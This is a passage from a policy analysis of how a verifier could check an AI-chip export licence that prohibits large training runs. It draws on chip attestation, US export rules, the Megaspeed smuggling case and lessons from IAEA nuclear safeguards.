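A signed answer can come from anywhere with an internet connection. To find out roughly where the chip is, the verifier can measure how long the answer takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in an optical fibre, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away by cable.

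Suppose the licensee says that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the verifier has a trusted server in nearby Singapore. An answer within three milliseconds would put the chip within 300 kilometres of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The licensee can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but it can't make the signal travel faster. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no technology can exceed. Even then, an answer from Shanghai would take at least 25 milliseconds.

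In practice, the chip needs time to sign, routers add delays, and cables rarely run straight. Every millisecond the verifier allows for these delays adds at least 100 kilometres to the possible distance. With an allowance of ten milliseconds, the Singapore server could still rule out Shanghai, but not Jakarta. Servers in several cities would narrow down the area, although probably not to a single building. The method therefore works well for ruling out a move to a distant country, but poorly for ruling out a move across town or over a nearby border.

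Together, the two checks establish that this chip answered and roughly where it was at the time. They don't show that the list of chips is complete or what the chip was computing. A chip could sign the verifier's number in the middle of a prohibited training run.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia introduced its tracking service, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and originally described it as optional, but it has since become a condition of business for some customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had earlier covered a report that Southeast Asian cloud companies must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

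Nvidia says the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export control agency. The company will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that its products are where they are allowed to be. The announced requirement would cover many licensees that rent out chips, but it may not cover an internet company that runs a large fleet for its own products.

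Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, a page by a cloud software vendor, lists three supported chip generations (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), with attestation available only on the two newer ones. If so, the service can monitor an H100 or H200, which are both Hopper chips, but can't cryptographically confirm its identity. This matters because the H200 is the type of chip that the US government has been most willing to let China buy. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The revision replaced a presumption that the Bureau would refuse such exports with case-by-case review. One of its conditions relies on buyers to check their own customers, so that nobody else gains prohibited remote access to the chips.

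The software's data could also help a verifier learn how the chips are used. It records power draw, utilisation, memory traffic and the state of the links between chips, which are among the signals that Rahman and Tajdari's training detector uses. But TechSpot reports that the customer manages the agent that collects the data, so a licensee could try to falsify the readings. Nvidia also offers only the chips' identity and location for government audits.

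Still, a verifier could use attestation for more than counting chips. If it requested the signed firmware hashes often enough, it could confirm that the chips were running the firmware that logs Shavit's weight snapshots.

### Bills on chip location

Members of Congress have tried to make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a group of representatives introduced a version in the House. Starting six months after the bill became law, advanced chips would need a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. Exporters would also have to tell the Bureau if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised place or tampered with. If neither version becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

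Nvidia presents its own tracking requirement as company policy and says it looks forward to working with Congress on smuggling. A legal requirement would be more useful to a verifier because it could cover every chipmaker and wouldn't depend on which customers a company chooses to monitor. But a law like the Chip Security Act would mainly help establish where chips are, and wouldn't stop a licensee from training whatever it liked at the approved address.

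### The US rule of November 2026

The newest US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is about who gets to use the chips. It became public on 16 November and took effect three days later. Until then, US export controls had focused on where chips went and who received them. The Bureau had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country.

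Under the rule's first main provision, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to significant computing power, directly or through others. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that there are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

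The second provision covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers unusually likely places for diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries, unless the chips are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

The Bureau's stated aim, which is close to that of the hypothetical licence, is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on US chips. But the rule restricts access to computing power, whatever the customer does with it. The Bureau will review licence applications case by case, so it could add a condition on training.

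"Significant" has a precise meaning. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The conversion for the example fleet is:

> TPP per chip = 1,000 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 16,000
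>
> chips at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. The threshold therefore happens to allow a run of roughly 10^25 FLOP per year, a tenth of the run that the example licence prohibits. A customer that rented just under the limit from each of eleven data centres would have enough chips for the full 10^26. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share resources and work as a unified whole. It is much less clear whether data centres owned by eleven unrelated companies would count as linked because one customer connects their chips.

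### What due diligence can reveal

To comply, exporters and data centres have to investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If a data centre starts serving restricted customers after it received the chips, even a year later, it needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

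Ownership checks suit a rule about who the customer is, but they reveal very little about what the customer computes. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. A company could rent 5,000 chips for a recommender system and train a language model on them instead. The data centre's documents would correctly identify the company and might include a contract for a permitted service, so someone would have to inspect the computation itself to detect the switch.

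*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as a general weakness of export controls. The controls rely on somebody being able to verify how a buyer uses the chips, notice when chips pass through a third country and prevent remote access, but they provide no way to do any of this.

The legal basis may also be contested, given the Bureau's earlier view of cloud services. Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide, but also supports a law that would explicitly authorise the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so details such as the threshold could still change.

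### The Megaspeed case

The rule appeared during a scandal about Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy about 240,000 chips, thirty times as many as the example run needs for a year. Nobody has shown in court how many of Megaspeed's chips, if any, left where they were supposed to be.

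US officials did not miss the company. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline on 16 November:

- In 2024, the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation.
- In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, US agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
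- The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

The departments didn't say what the inspectors found in June 2025. The inspectors may have found serious problems that the departments are keeping secret because of the criminal case, or they may have found racks of chips exactly where the paperwork listed them. A verifier in a similar position would need to record which serial numbers it checked, since a statement that an inspection took place doesn't show which chips it covered.

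Later events suggest that stopping direct sales isn't enough. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found these imports even though Nvidia says it had cut the company off. At the same assumed price, $787 million would buy almost 16,000 chips. Nvidia often sells to companies that build its chips into servers, so a blacklisted buyer may still be able to order from them. If every new chip had needed to attest before it would run, and Nvidia had checked the attestations against its blacklist, it might have noticed the deliveries much earlier.

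The US government added Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Blacklisting can stop a company from getting more chips, but on this timescale it would come far too late to stop a training run that the example fleet could finish in 29 days.

### Chips that move and chips that stay

The allegations against Megaspeed include two different situations. In the first, chips physically ended up in China. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) describes a GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The Taiwanese company Gigabyte built the rack and is investigating the reports. If the reports are correct, at least one rack reached China, but they don't show how many others did. One rack's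 72 chips are far too few for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

A location check should expose a rack like this, provided its chips respond. A smuggler has no reason to install tracking software, so the chips would most likely not respond. The verifier would then have to find out whether the rack was in Shanghai, in a warehouse or broken.

The other situation is harder for tracking to handle. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba. If that is true, the chips could have passed every test of identity and location, because they were in Malaysia as declared. Malaysian officials had made verification visits, which the ministry calls routine monitoring, to data centres that Speedmatrix used.

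The arrangement may have been legal, since the Bureau had long treated remote access as outside its rules. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's new statements on whether such earlier services were legal "contestable". Malaysia's investment authority is now advising data centres not to host or serve the blacklisted companies. Following this advice again means checking the customer's name, and a new company with different owners on paper would pass that check.

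Of the two, the reported arrangement in Johor is more relevant to the hypothetical licence, because a licensee can break the condition without moving any chips if it lets a partner train on them at the declared address.

### Prosecutions and estimates of smuggling

Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice. In Texas, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 in a scheme that used false shipping documents to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

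Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports recent charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. AI servers commonly hold eight chips each. If these did, the case involves about 7,300 chips, close to the 7,900 that the example's 10^26 FLOP run needs to finish in a year. The charges have not been proved, and smuggled servers may end up with many buyers. But the case suggests that a single network could plausibly move enough hardware for one prohibited run.

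Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators found, so researchers have tried to estimate the total. A 2025 CNAS report estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI used allegations to estimate a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but that figure covers a different period and uses a different unit.

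| Number of chips | Share a licensee would need for 10^26 FLOP in a year | Runs of 10^26 FLOP per year if all the chips worked together |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (CNAS, low) | 79% | 1.3 |
| 140,000 (CNAS, middle) | 6% | 18 |
| 300,000 (Epoch AI, allegations) | 3% | 38 |

The table treats every chip as equal to one in the example fleet, which overstates the capability of older types. The large uncertainty in the estimates matters less for the licensee's claim than its size suggests, because even the lowest estimate is enough for one run. A verifier therefore can't assume that hidden chips are too scarce to worry about. Under the middle estimate, a licensee would have to obtain about one in eighteen of the smuggled chips.

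### How many checks the US government makes

The Bureau sends officials abroad for *end-use checks*, visiting buyers to confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyers are using them as promised. Its roughly 1,500 checks a year have to cover everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. According to CNAS, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia in 2025, although the region includes four of the five countries the Bureau now considers especially risky.

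According to Tan's article, Malaysia alone had 55 data centres in operation in November 2026, and 117 approved projects in total. Visiting each of the 55 once a month would take 660 checks a year, or 44% of the Bureau's worldwide total. Fewer checks would be needed in practice, since not all of the data centres hold restricted chips. But the comparison suggests the Bureau can't regularly inspect the region's data centres with the staff it has had.

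For a single licensee, the difficult part is deciding what inspectors should do on site. Checking that a building contains AI servers takes an afternoon, but drawing a random sample from the whole fleet and having those chips sign a new number in front of the inspector takes more preparation. If the licence restricts training, the inspector also needs logs or measurements, which ordinary end-use checks don't provide.

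Companies can do some of this work. Nvidia already visits customers, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company at the centre of the Nvidia controversy has announced an inventory audit of all its restricted chips. An audit that a suspected company commissions is weak evidence if the auditor starts from the company's own list. It would be much stronger if the auditor started from the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers, added customs data, and made the company explain every missing serial number.

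### Repairs, scrap, resale and other chipmakers

An inventory goes out of date even when everyone is honest, because chips fail. At CNAS's failure rate, the licensee would retire about 15,000 chips from the example fleet over three years. If it secretly repaired just over half of them, it would have enough chips to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a year. A chip should stay on the inventory until the chipmaker has received it back or an inspector has seen it destroyed.

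Repairs also make the records harder to match. A workshop may replace the processor but keep the server, or move a working processor to another board. The serial number on the case then no longer matches the processor's key. Inspectors who read only the label could count a chip twice or miss one. It would help to identify chips in the inventory mainly by their keys and treat labels as secondary.

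Spare chips can't attest while they are in a box. If the licensee keeps 2,000 spares, the verifier could count them, seal the boxes and request a signed response from each chip when it goes into service. Without seals, the licensee could use the spares for training in an undeclared room for most of the year and return them to the shelf before the next count.

Used chips cause a similar problem when a licensee wants to sell them, which may happen after four or five years, when they are no longer competitive but can still train models. The November rule applies to later transfers too, even if the new owner had nothing to do with the original export. But the record stays complete only if each seller reports the sale and each buyer keeps the chips responding to checks, and the chips can no longer be tracked if even one owner does neither.

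Chips from other makers are probably the largest gap. Nvidia's records don't cover Huawei processors, and the US government has no reason to expect Huawei to share its sales records. A Chinese licensee could legally own tens of thousands of such chips, which the hypothetical licence covers but attestation through Nvidia does not. The licensee could declare them and let inspectors count them, but inspectors would need site visits, electricity bills and former employees to check whether it had declared them all.

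These gaps matter more for larger inventories. A verifier could accept 1% of the example fleet being missing for innocent reasons, just as it could accept a similar share of unexplained chip-days. But 1% of the world's frontier chips would be about 202,000, enough for about 25 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year. Inventory attestation can therefore give fairly strong evidence about the chips a licensee bought openly from a cooperating chipmaker, but it can't show that the licensee has no access to other chips.

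## What arms inspectors learned about certifying an absence

A verifier with a good inventory still has to decide what to say about chips that nobody has shown it. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can weigh the uranium and plutonium that a state declares, but other governments also want to know whether the state has any that it hasn't declared.

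### Correct and complete declarations

Inspectors call a declaration *correct* if everything in it is true, and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a state declares a store of 50 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors find exactly that amount there. The declaration is correct, but it isn't complete if the state keeps another ten kilograms in a tunnel. Inspectors can test correctness by measuring what was declared, but to test completeness they have to search for undeclared material, often without knowing where to look.

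The licensee's statement about its declared work concerns correctness, while its statements that there was no undeclared work and that there are no undeclared chips concern completeness. A chip is more like a uranium enrichment plant than like plutonium, because it can be declared while part of its output is left out of the declaration.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had to place all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to check the fuel for its research reactors, and found it where it should have been. In other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors didn't enter, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq was also building much larger enrichment plants elsewhere.

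The IAEA learned the extent of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. Defectors, foreign intelligence, captured documents and uranium particles wiped from surfaces helped expose it. Earlier inspectors had followed the rules, which required them to check declared material at declared places. A verifier could likewise inspect one hall on a licensee's campus thoroughly and miss prohibited training in the hall next door.

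The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement it has offered to states since 1997. Besides their nuclear material, states that accept it report such things as uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and can take samples there. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) quotes the purpose of this access as "to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities".

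An export licence could copy much of this. The licensee would have to list every building it controls that has enough electricity for a large cluster, all the AI chips it buys from any maker, and all the computing it rents. Inspectors could then visit any of those places at short notice, whether or not the licensee says there are chips inside.

Wider access still doesn't reveal a site that nobody suspects. The IAEA's own head of safeguards conceded that the Protocol isn't enough to discover all undeclared activities at undeclared locations (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

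### What the IAEA concludes when it finds nothing

The strongest statement the IAEA makes about a state is its *broader conclusion*. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Heinonen, 2014) quotes the statement for 2010. The IAEA reported that it had seen no sign that the state had diverted any of its declared material from peaceful use, and no sign of material or work that the state hadn't declared. From this it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

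The IAEA draws its conclusion about the whole country from two findings about what inspectors saw. This inference is reasonable only if the inspectors would probably have noticed something if it were there. That is why the IAEA draws the broader conclusion only for states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol. For these states, it checks whether all its information is consistent, including the state's reports, inspection results, environmental samples, satellite images and trade data.

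If the IAEA can't yet rule out undeclared activities, it draws a narrower conclusion that covers only "declared nuclear material". In 2024 it had safeguards agreements in force with 190 states, and 137 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. Of those 137, only 75 received the broader conclusion, while 61 received the narrower one because the IAEA was still evaluating them. Another 31 states, which had no Additional Protocol, also received the narrower conclusion. The IAEA drew no conclusion for 15 states with an outdated agreement for small quantities of material.

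The evaluation can take many years. South Africa accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1991 and the Additional Protocol in 2002, but according to Heinonen it first received the broader conclusion in the statement for 2010. Progress has also been slow recently. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the IAEA's board in June 2026, puts the number of states with the broader conclusion at 75 again, with 63 still under evaluation.

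A state can also fail to get the conclusion through no fault of its own. Ukraine didn't receive it for 2025 because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared, although they found nothing suspicious. Iran's lack of cooperation had a more severe effect, leaving the IAEA unable to draw any conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities.

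The verifier of an export licence would need a similar choice of statements. In the first year, it might be able to confirm the declared chips and the work they did, but not yet that the licensee had no others. If the only options were "compliant" and "in breach", the verifier would be under pressure to call a licensee compliant before looking for hidden chips.

A good record can also lead inspectors to relax too much. Kuperman and colleagues criticise the IAEA for reducing checks at declared plants once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared ones. This saves money, but if the IAEA has missed an undeclared plant, it will also be checking the declared ones less closely.

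### Material unaccounted for

Even at declared plants, nuclear accounts rarely balance. Inspectors can count sealed fuel rods, but a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel handles it as liquid and powder. The operator has to compare its books with what it can measure:

> material unaccounted for = (stock at the start + receipts − shipments) − stock measured at the end

Japan's reprocessing plants recovered no plutonium in 2025, yet 3.2 kilograms of a stock of almost 3,800 kilograms were unaccounted for at the end of the year. The Japanese Office for Atomic Energy Policy explains in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) that such a difference may come from measurement errors or from plutonium sticking to equipment. The IAEA still drew the broader conclusion for Japan, so a small imbalance doesn't prevent it.

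Small percentages matter because a bomb needs so little material. The IAEA's threshold for plutonium, called a significant quantity, is 8 kilograms. Lyman gives a formula for the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to detect:

> detectable loss = 3.29 × relative measurement error × plutonium processed between stocktakes

The factor 3.29 is the sum of two 1.645s, one to keep false alarms at 5% and the other to keep the chance of missing a real loss at 5%. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the formula in 1990 to the large plant planned at Rokkasho in Japan. With a measurement error of 1% and one stocktake a year, the detectable loss was 246 kilograms, or about 30 bombs' worth. These figures imply that the plant would process about 7,500 kilograms a year. If 8 kilograms disappeared, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when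 nothing was missing.

The older plant at Tokai shows what such gaps look like in practice. In January 2003, Japanese officials announced that the plant had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than they estimated the used fuel had contained. This is a slightly different quantity from material unaccounted for, because one side of the comparison is an estimate of what arrived. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports how the government explained most of it three months later:

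| Explanation | Plutonium | In units of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed into liquid waste | 106 kg | 13 |
| Decayed during storage | 29 kg | 4 |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg | 1.5 |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg | 7 |
| Total | 206 kg | 26 |

The original gap was about 3% of the 6.9 tonnes of plutonium that the plant had extracted. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the waste, and that by 1998 the results differed from the operator's figures. The IAEA said it "remains confident" that nobody had diverted any material. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the revised figures so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

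A nearby fuel factory had a gap of about 69 kilograms in its plutonium accounts by 1994. The operator believed the plutonium was stuck inside its equipment, but its instruments could measure the stuck plutonium only to within about 15%, or ten kilograms, which is more than a bomb's worth. The IAEA wanted the operator to open the equipment and measure the plutonium directly. The operator refused until the dispute became public, then spent $100 million cleaning and replacing equipment, and reduced the gap to less than ten kilograms by late 1996.

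Kuperman and colleagues describe a dilemma for inspectors who suspect that nuclear material has been stolen. If they announce a possible theft, it will probably turn out to be a false alarm, but if they wait for an explanation, a real theft may go unanswered for years. The IAEA's advisers had recommended a 90–95% probability of detecting one bomb's worth of missing material. When the IAEA found that it couldn't achieve this at large plants, it adopted a weaker goal based on what its instruments could detect.

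The verifier of a chip fleet may also be tempted to base the number of unexplained chip-days it tolerates on what the licensee's accounting can achieve. The licensee may then pass every year while leaving enough chip-days unexplained for a prohibited run. The verifier should instead base the limit on the size of a prohibited run, even if honest licensees then struggle to meet it.

With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the example fleet is easier to account for than a large plutonium plant. Inspectors need to be able to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium, about 0.1% of such a plant's yearly throughput, so a measurement error of 1% is ten times too large. A prohibited training run would use 8% of the fleet's yearly computing capacity, so an unexplained share of 20% is two and a half times too large. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the same share would be 25 times too large.

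Accounting can detect real losses, but slowly. In 2005, a pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked liquid containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium. Lyman reports that the plant's material accounts gave the first sign of the leak, which the safety instruments had missed. By then the pipe had been leaking for about eight months, whereas the example fleet could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

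### Reconstructing South Africa's production

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, took them apart and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 without mentioning them. The IAEA then had to verify that the country's list of nuclear material and installations was complete, which meant working out how much highly enriched uranium a pilot plant had produced since the 1970s.

The obvious method, comparing the uranium that went into the plant with what came out, worked poorly because most of the uranium-235 was in the waste. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, says the waste filled more than 270 cylinders. The plant's operators considered the contents almost worthless, so they had never measured them precisely. A small error in measuring the waste could therefore mean a large error in the estimated amount of bomb material.

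The inspectors turned to the plant's operating records instead. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how they checked electricity use, the availability of individual stages, operating settings, and registers of what entered and left the plant. South Africa had kept many records from the mid-1970s, although the safeguards agreement required it to keep them for only five years. Without the older records, the inspectors might have been unable to reconstruct the plant's past operation.

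In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations published by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an inspector describes working on the estimate. Before anyone told him how much uranium South Africa had declared, he calculated how much the plant could reasonably have produced. He also says the team would have had no chance without help from the scientists and operators who had worked there.

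In September 1993, after 22 inspection missions, the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. The conclusion was worded this carefully because the inspectors had reduced the discrepancy to a size they considered normal for old records but hadn't eliminated it, and they still had to resolve another one at a second plant.

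The South African method could work for a chip fleet if the licence requires the licensee to keep its records long enough. Electricity bills, repair tickets, job schedules, network logs and customers' invoices are kept for different purposes, often by different departments or companies, so anyone faking a year of inference would have to make them all agree. Before they see the licensee's declaration, the verifier's analysts should also estimate how much computing the fleet did, so that the declared figure doesn't influence theirs.

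The case also shows how a true statement can mislead. In its 1992 report, the IAEA said it had found "no evidence" that South Africa's lists of nuclear material and installations were incomplete. Six months later, President de Klerk announced that the country had built the bombs. The report was probably right about the material, since South Africa had melted down the bombs' uranium and declared it. Stumpf argues that the treaty didn't oblige South Africa to disclose a programme it had already ended.

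During the 1992 investigation, inspectors visited the Vastrap test site in the Kalahari Desert. They saw a corrugated metal building, which their hosts described as a store and workshop. They found no evidence of a bomb test, and none had taken place there. But Stumpf says South Africa had built a corrugated iron shed over one of the two shafts it had prepared for a test, and that shed was probably the building the inspectors saw.

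A licensee could account for every chip at the end of the year and still have trained a prohibited model in March. The declaration therefore has to cover past work as well as current stock. The licence should also forbid destroying relevant records. South Africa, for example, finished destroying most of its classified weapons documents on 23 March 1993, the day before de Klerk announced that the country had built and dismantled nuclear weapons.

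### Missing records in Iraq, 2002–2003

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons without inspectors present. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 after four years away, Iraq said it had no such weapons left, but it couldn't document all the destruction.

The inspectors compared what Iraq had produced or imported with what it could show it had used or destroyed, and found large gaps. For instance, an Iraqi air force document suggested that the country had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had claimed, which left around 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unexplained. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council in February 2003 that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he couldn't rule out that they did.

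The US government treated such gaps as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded Iraq in March. Investigators then found some old munitions but no stockpiles, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq's earlier lies had made its true statements hard to believe, and by destroying the weapons in secret it had removed the best evidence in its favour.

For a chip licence, this supports the rule that too many unexplained chip-days should lead to more inspections, not to an accusation. The verifier's reports should also say that such a gap is not a finding that a run took place.

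The IAEA had an easier task in the same months, because it was looking for a revived nuclear programme. Enriching uranium takes large plants, special equipment and a lot of electricity, and it leaves traces. Weapons that Iraq may have blown up 12 years earlier were much harder to rule out. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme, which turned out to be right.

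### What transfers to chips

Like an enrichment plant, a hidden cluster needs specialised equipment from a few manufacturers, a building and a large power supply. The 7,900 chips that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year would fill about 1,000 eight-chip servers, which a licensee with a day's warning could hardly remove undetected. Short-notice inspections, purchase records and satellite images therefore work reasonably well for clusters too.

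Nuclear inspectors have also encountered commercial secrecy. In 2004, inspectors at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant found large parts of it hidden behind walls and coverings, which Brazil said protected its technology. Brazil and the inspectors reached an agreement later that year. A licensee that wants to protect its code isn't necessarily hiding a violation, but before the first inspection, the licence should specify what the licensee may conceal.

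Nuclear work and AI training are much less alike in the evidence they leave behind. Nuclear work leaves particles that inspectors can find many years later. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) describes the IAEA's conclusion that three long-investigated locations belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. So physical evidence helped expose work that had ended around two decades earlier.

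Even physical evidence has limits. At Lavisan-Shian, another Iranian site, the IAEA (2025) considered further inquiries unlikely to succeed because Iran had levelled the site, much time had passed and information was missing.

A computation leaves much less behind than nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh or detect by wiping a surface. Once the licensee has overwritten a chip's memory and deleted the saved weights, an inspector can't tell from the chip whether it trained a model months earlier. The power company's records show only how much electricity the building used. Reliable evidence has to come from logs, weight snapshots or measurements made at the time, because the verifier can't collect them later.

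A prohibited model is also easier to hide than plutonium. Plutonium is a fixed quantity of metal, so inspectors who find some can lock it up and subtract it from the amount missing. Finding a copy of a prohibited model would prove that a training run took place, but seizing it wouldn't undo the violation, because the licensee could have other copies.

Verification of chip use therefore has to begin earlier. The IAEA could start in South Africa after the programme had ended and still learn a great deal, because the uranium still existed and the plant had kept its records. A verifier that arrives at a data centre in December can count the chips, but whether it can say anything about how they were used in January depends on what monitoring was in place at the time.

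### How many people would know

People can remember activity that is no longer in machine records. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. These could start with relatively little preparation, whereas monitoring built into or attached to chips can probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. But Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three layers as unclear.

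They say the chance that a whistleblower reports a prohibited run depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If *n* people know about the run and each independently has a chance *q* of reporting it during the year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, which rises with *n*.

| People who know | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
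| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | almost 100% |

Suppose the verifier initially puts the chance that the licensee has cheated at 10%, and each insider who knows of the cheating has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If cheating would require 500 people to know, a year of silence lowers the verifier's estimate to below 0.1%. With 100 people, the estimate falls to about 4%. With ten, it falls to about 9%, so the silence is almost no evidence of compliance.

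Author lists give a rough idea of how many people work on a large model. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists more than 500 contributors, but many of them worked on data, testing or features such as image recognition, and the project wasn't secret. A company that already trains permitted models could reuse its code, data and operations staff for a prohibited run, so the people who knew that the run broke the licence might number in the tens.

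People with something to report could be fewer still, because this violation depends partly on the total compute used across training sessions. An engineer may believe she is working on a permitted run of 10^25 FLOP, without knowing that nine earlier sessions trained the same weights. A technician who replaces a broken chip sees only a busy server. The licensee could leave both with nothing to report.

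The licence can make a violation harder to hide by increasing the number of people who would recognise one. It could require the licensee to tell all its technical staff what the limit is, how sessions add up and how to contact the verifier. It could also require the managers responsible for scheduling, power and networks to sign the parts of the declaration they know about. Anyone who falsified a total would then have to deceive or recruit those managers.

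The calculation also assumes that each insider decides independently whether to report. But the licensee picks whom to trust, and a threat from its government would discourage all of them at once. This is one reason Rahman rates rewards for whistleblowers as highly effective against companies but not against states. An insider might value being able to report from abroad, with protection for their family, more than a large payment.

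### Interviews and intelligence

Inspectors can interview employees who haven't come forward, but they have to find someone who knows about a violation. If ten of a licensee's 5,000 employees know about a prohibited run, interviewing 50 at random gives only about a 10% chance of reaching any of the ten, and that person may lie. It makes more sense to interview the people who assign chips to jobs, manage the power supply or approve large purchases. Inspectors can ask them separately about the same week and compare their answers with each other and with the logs.

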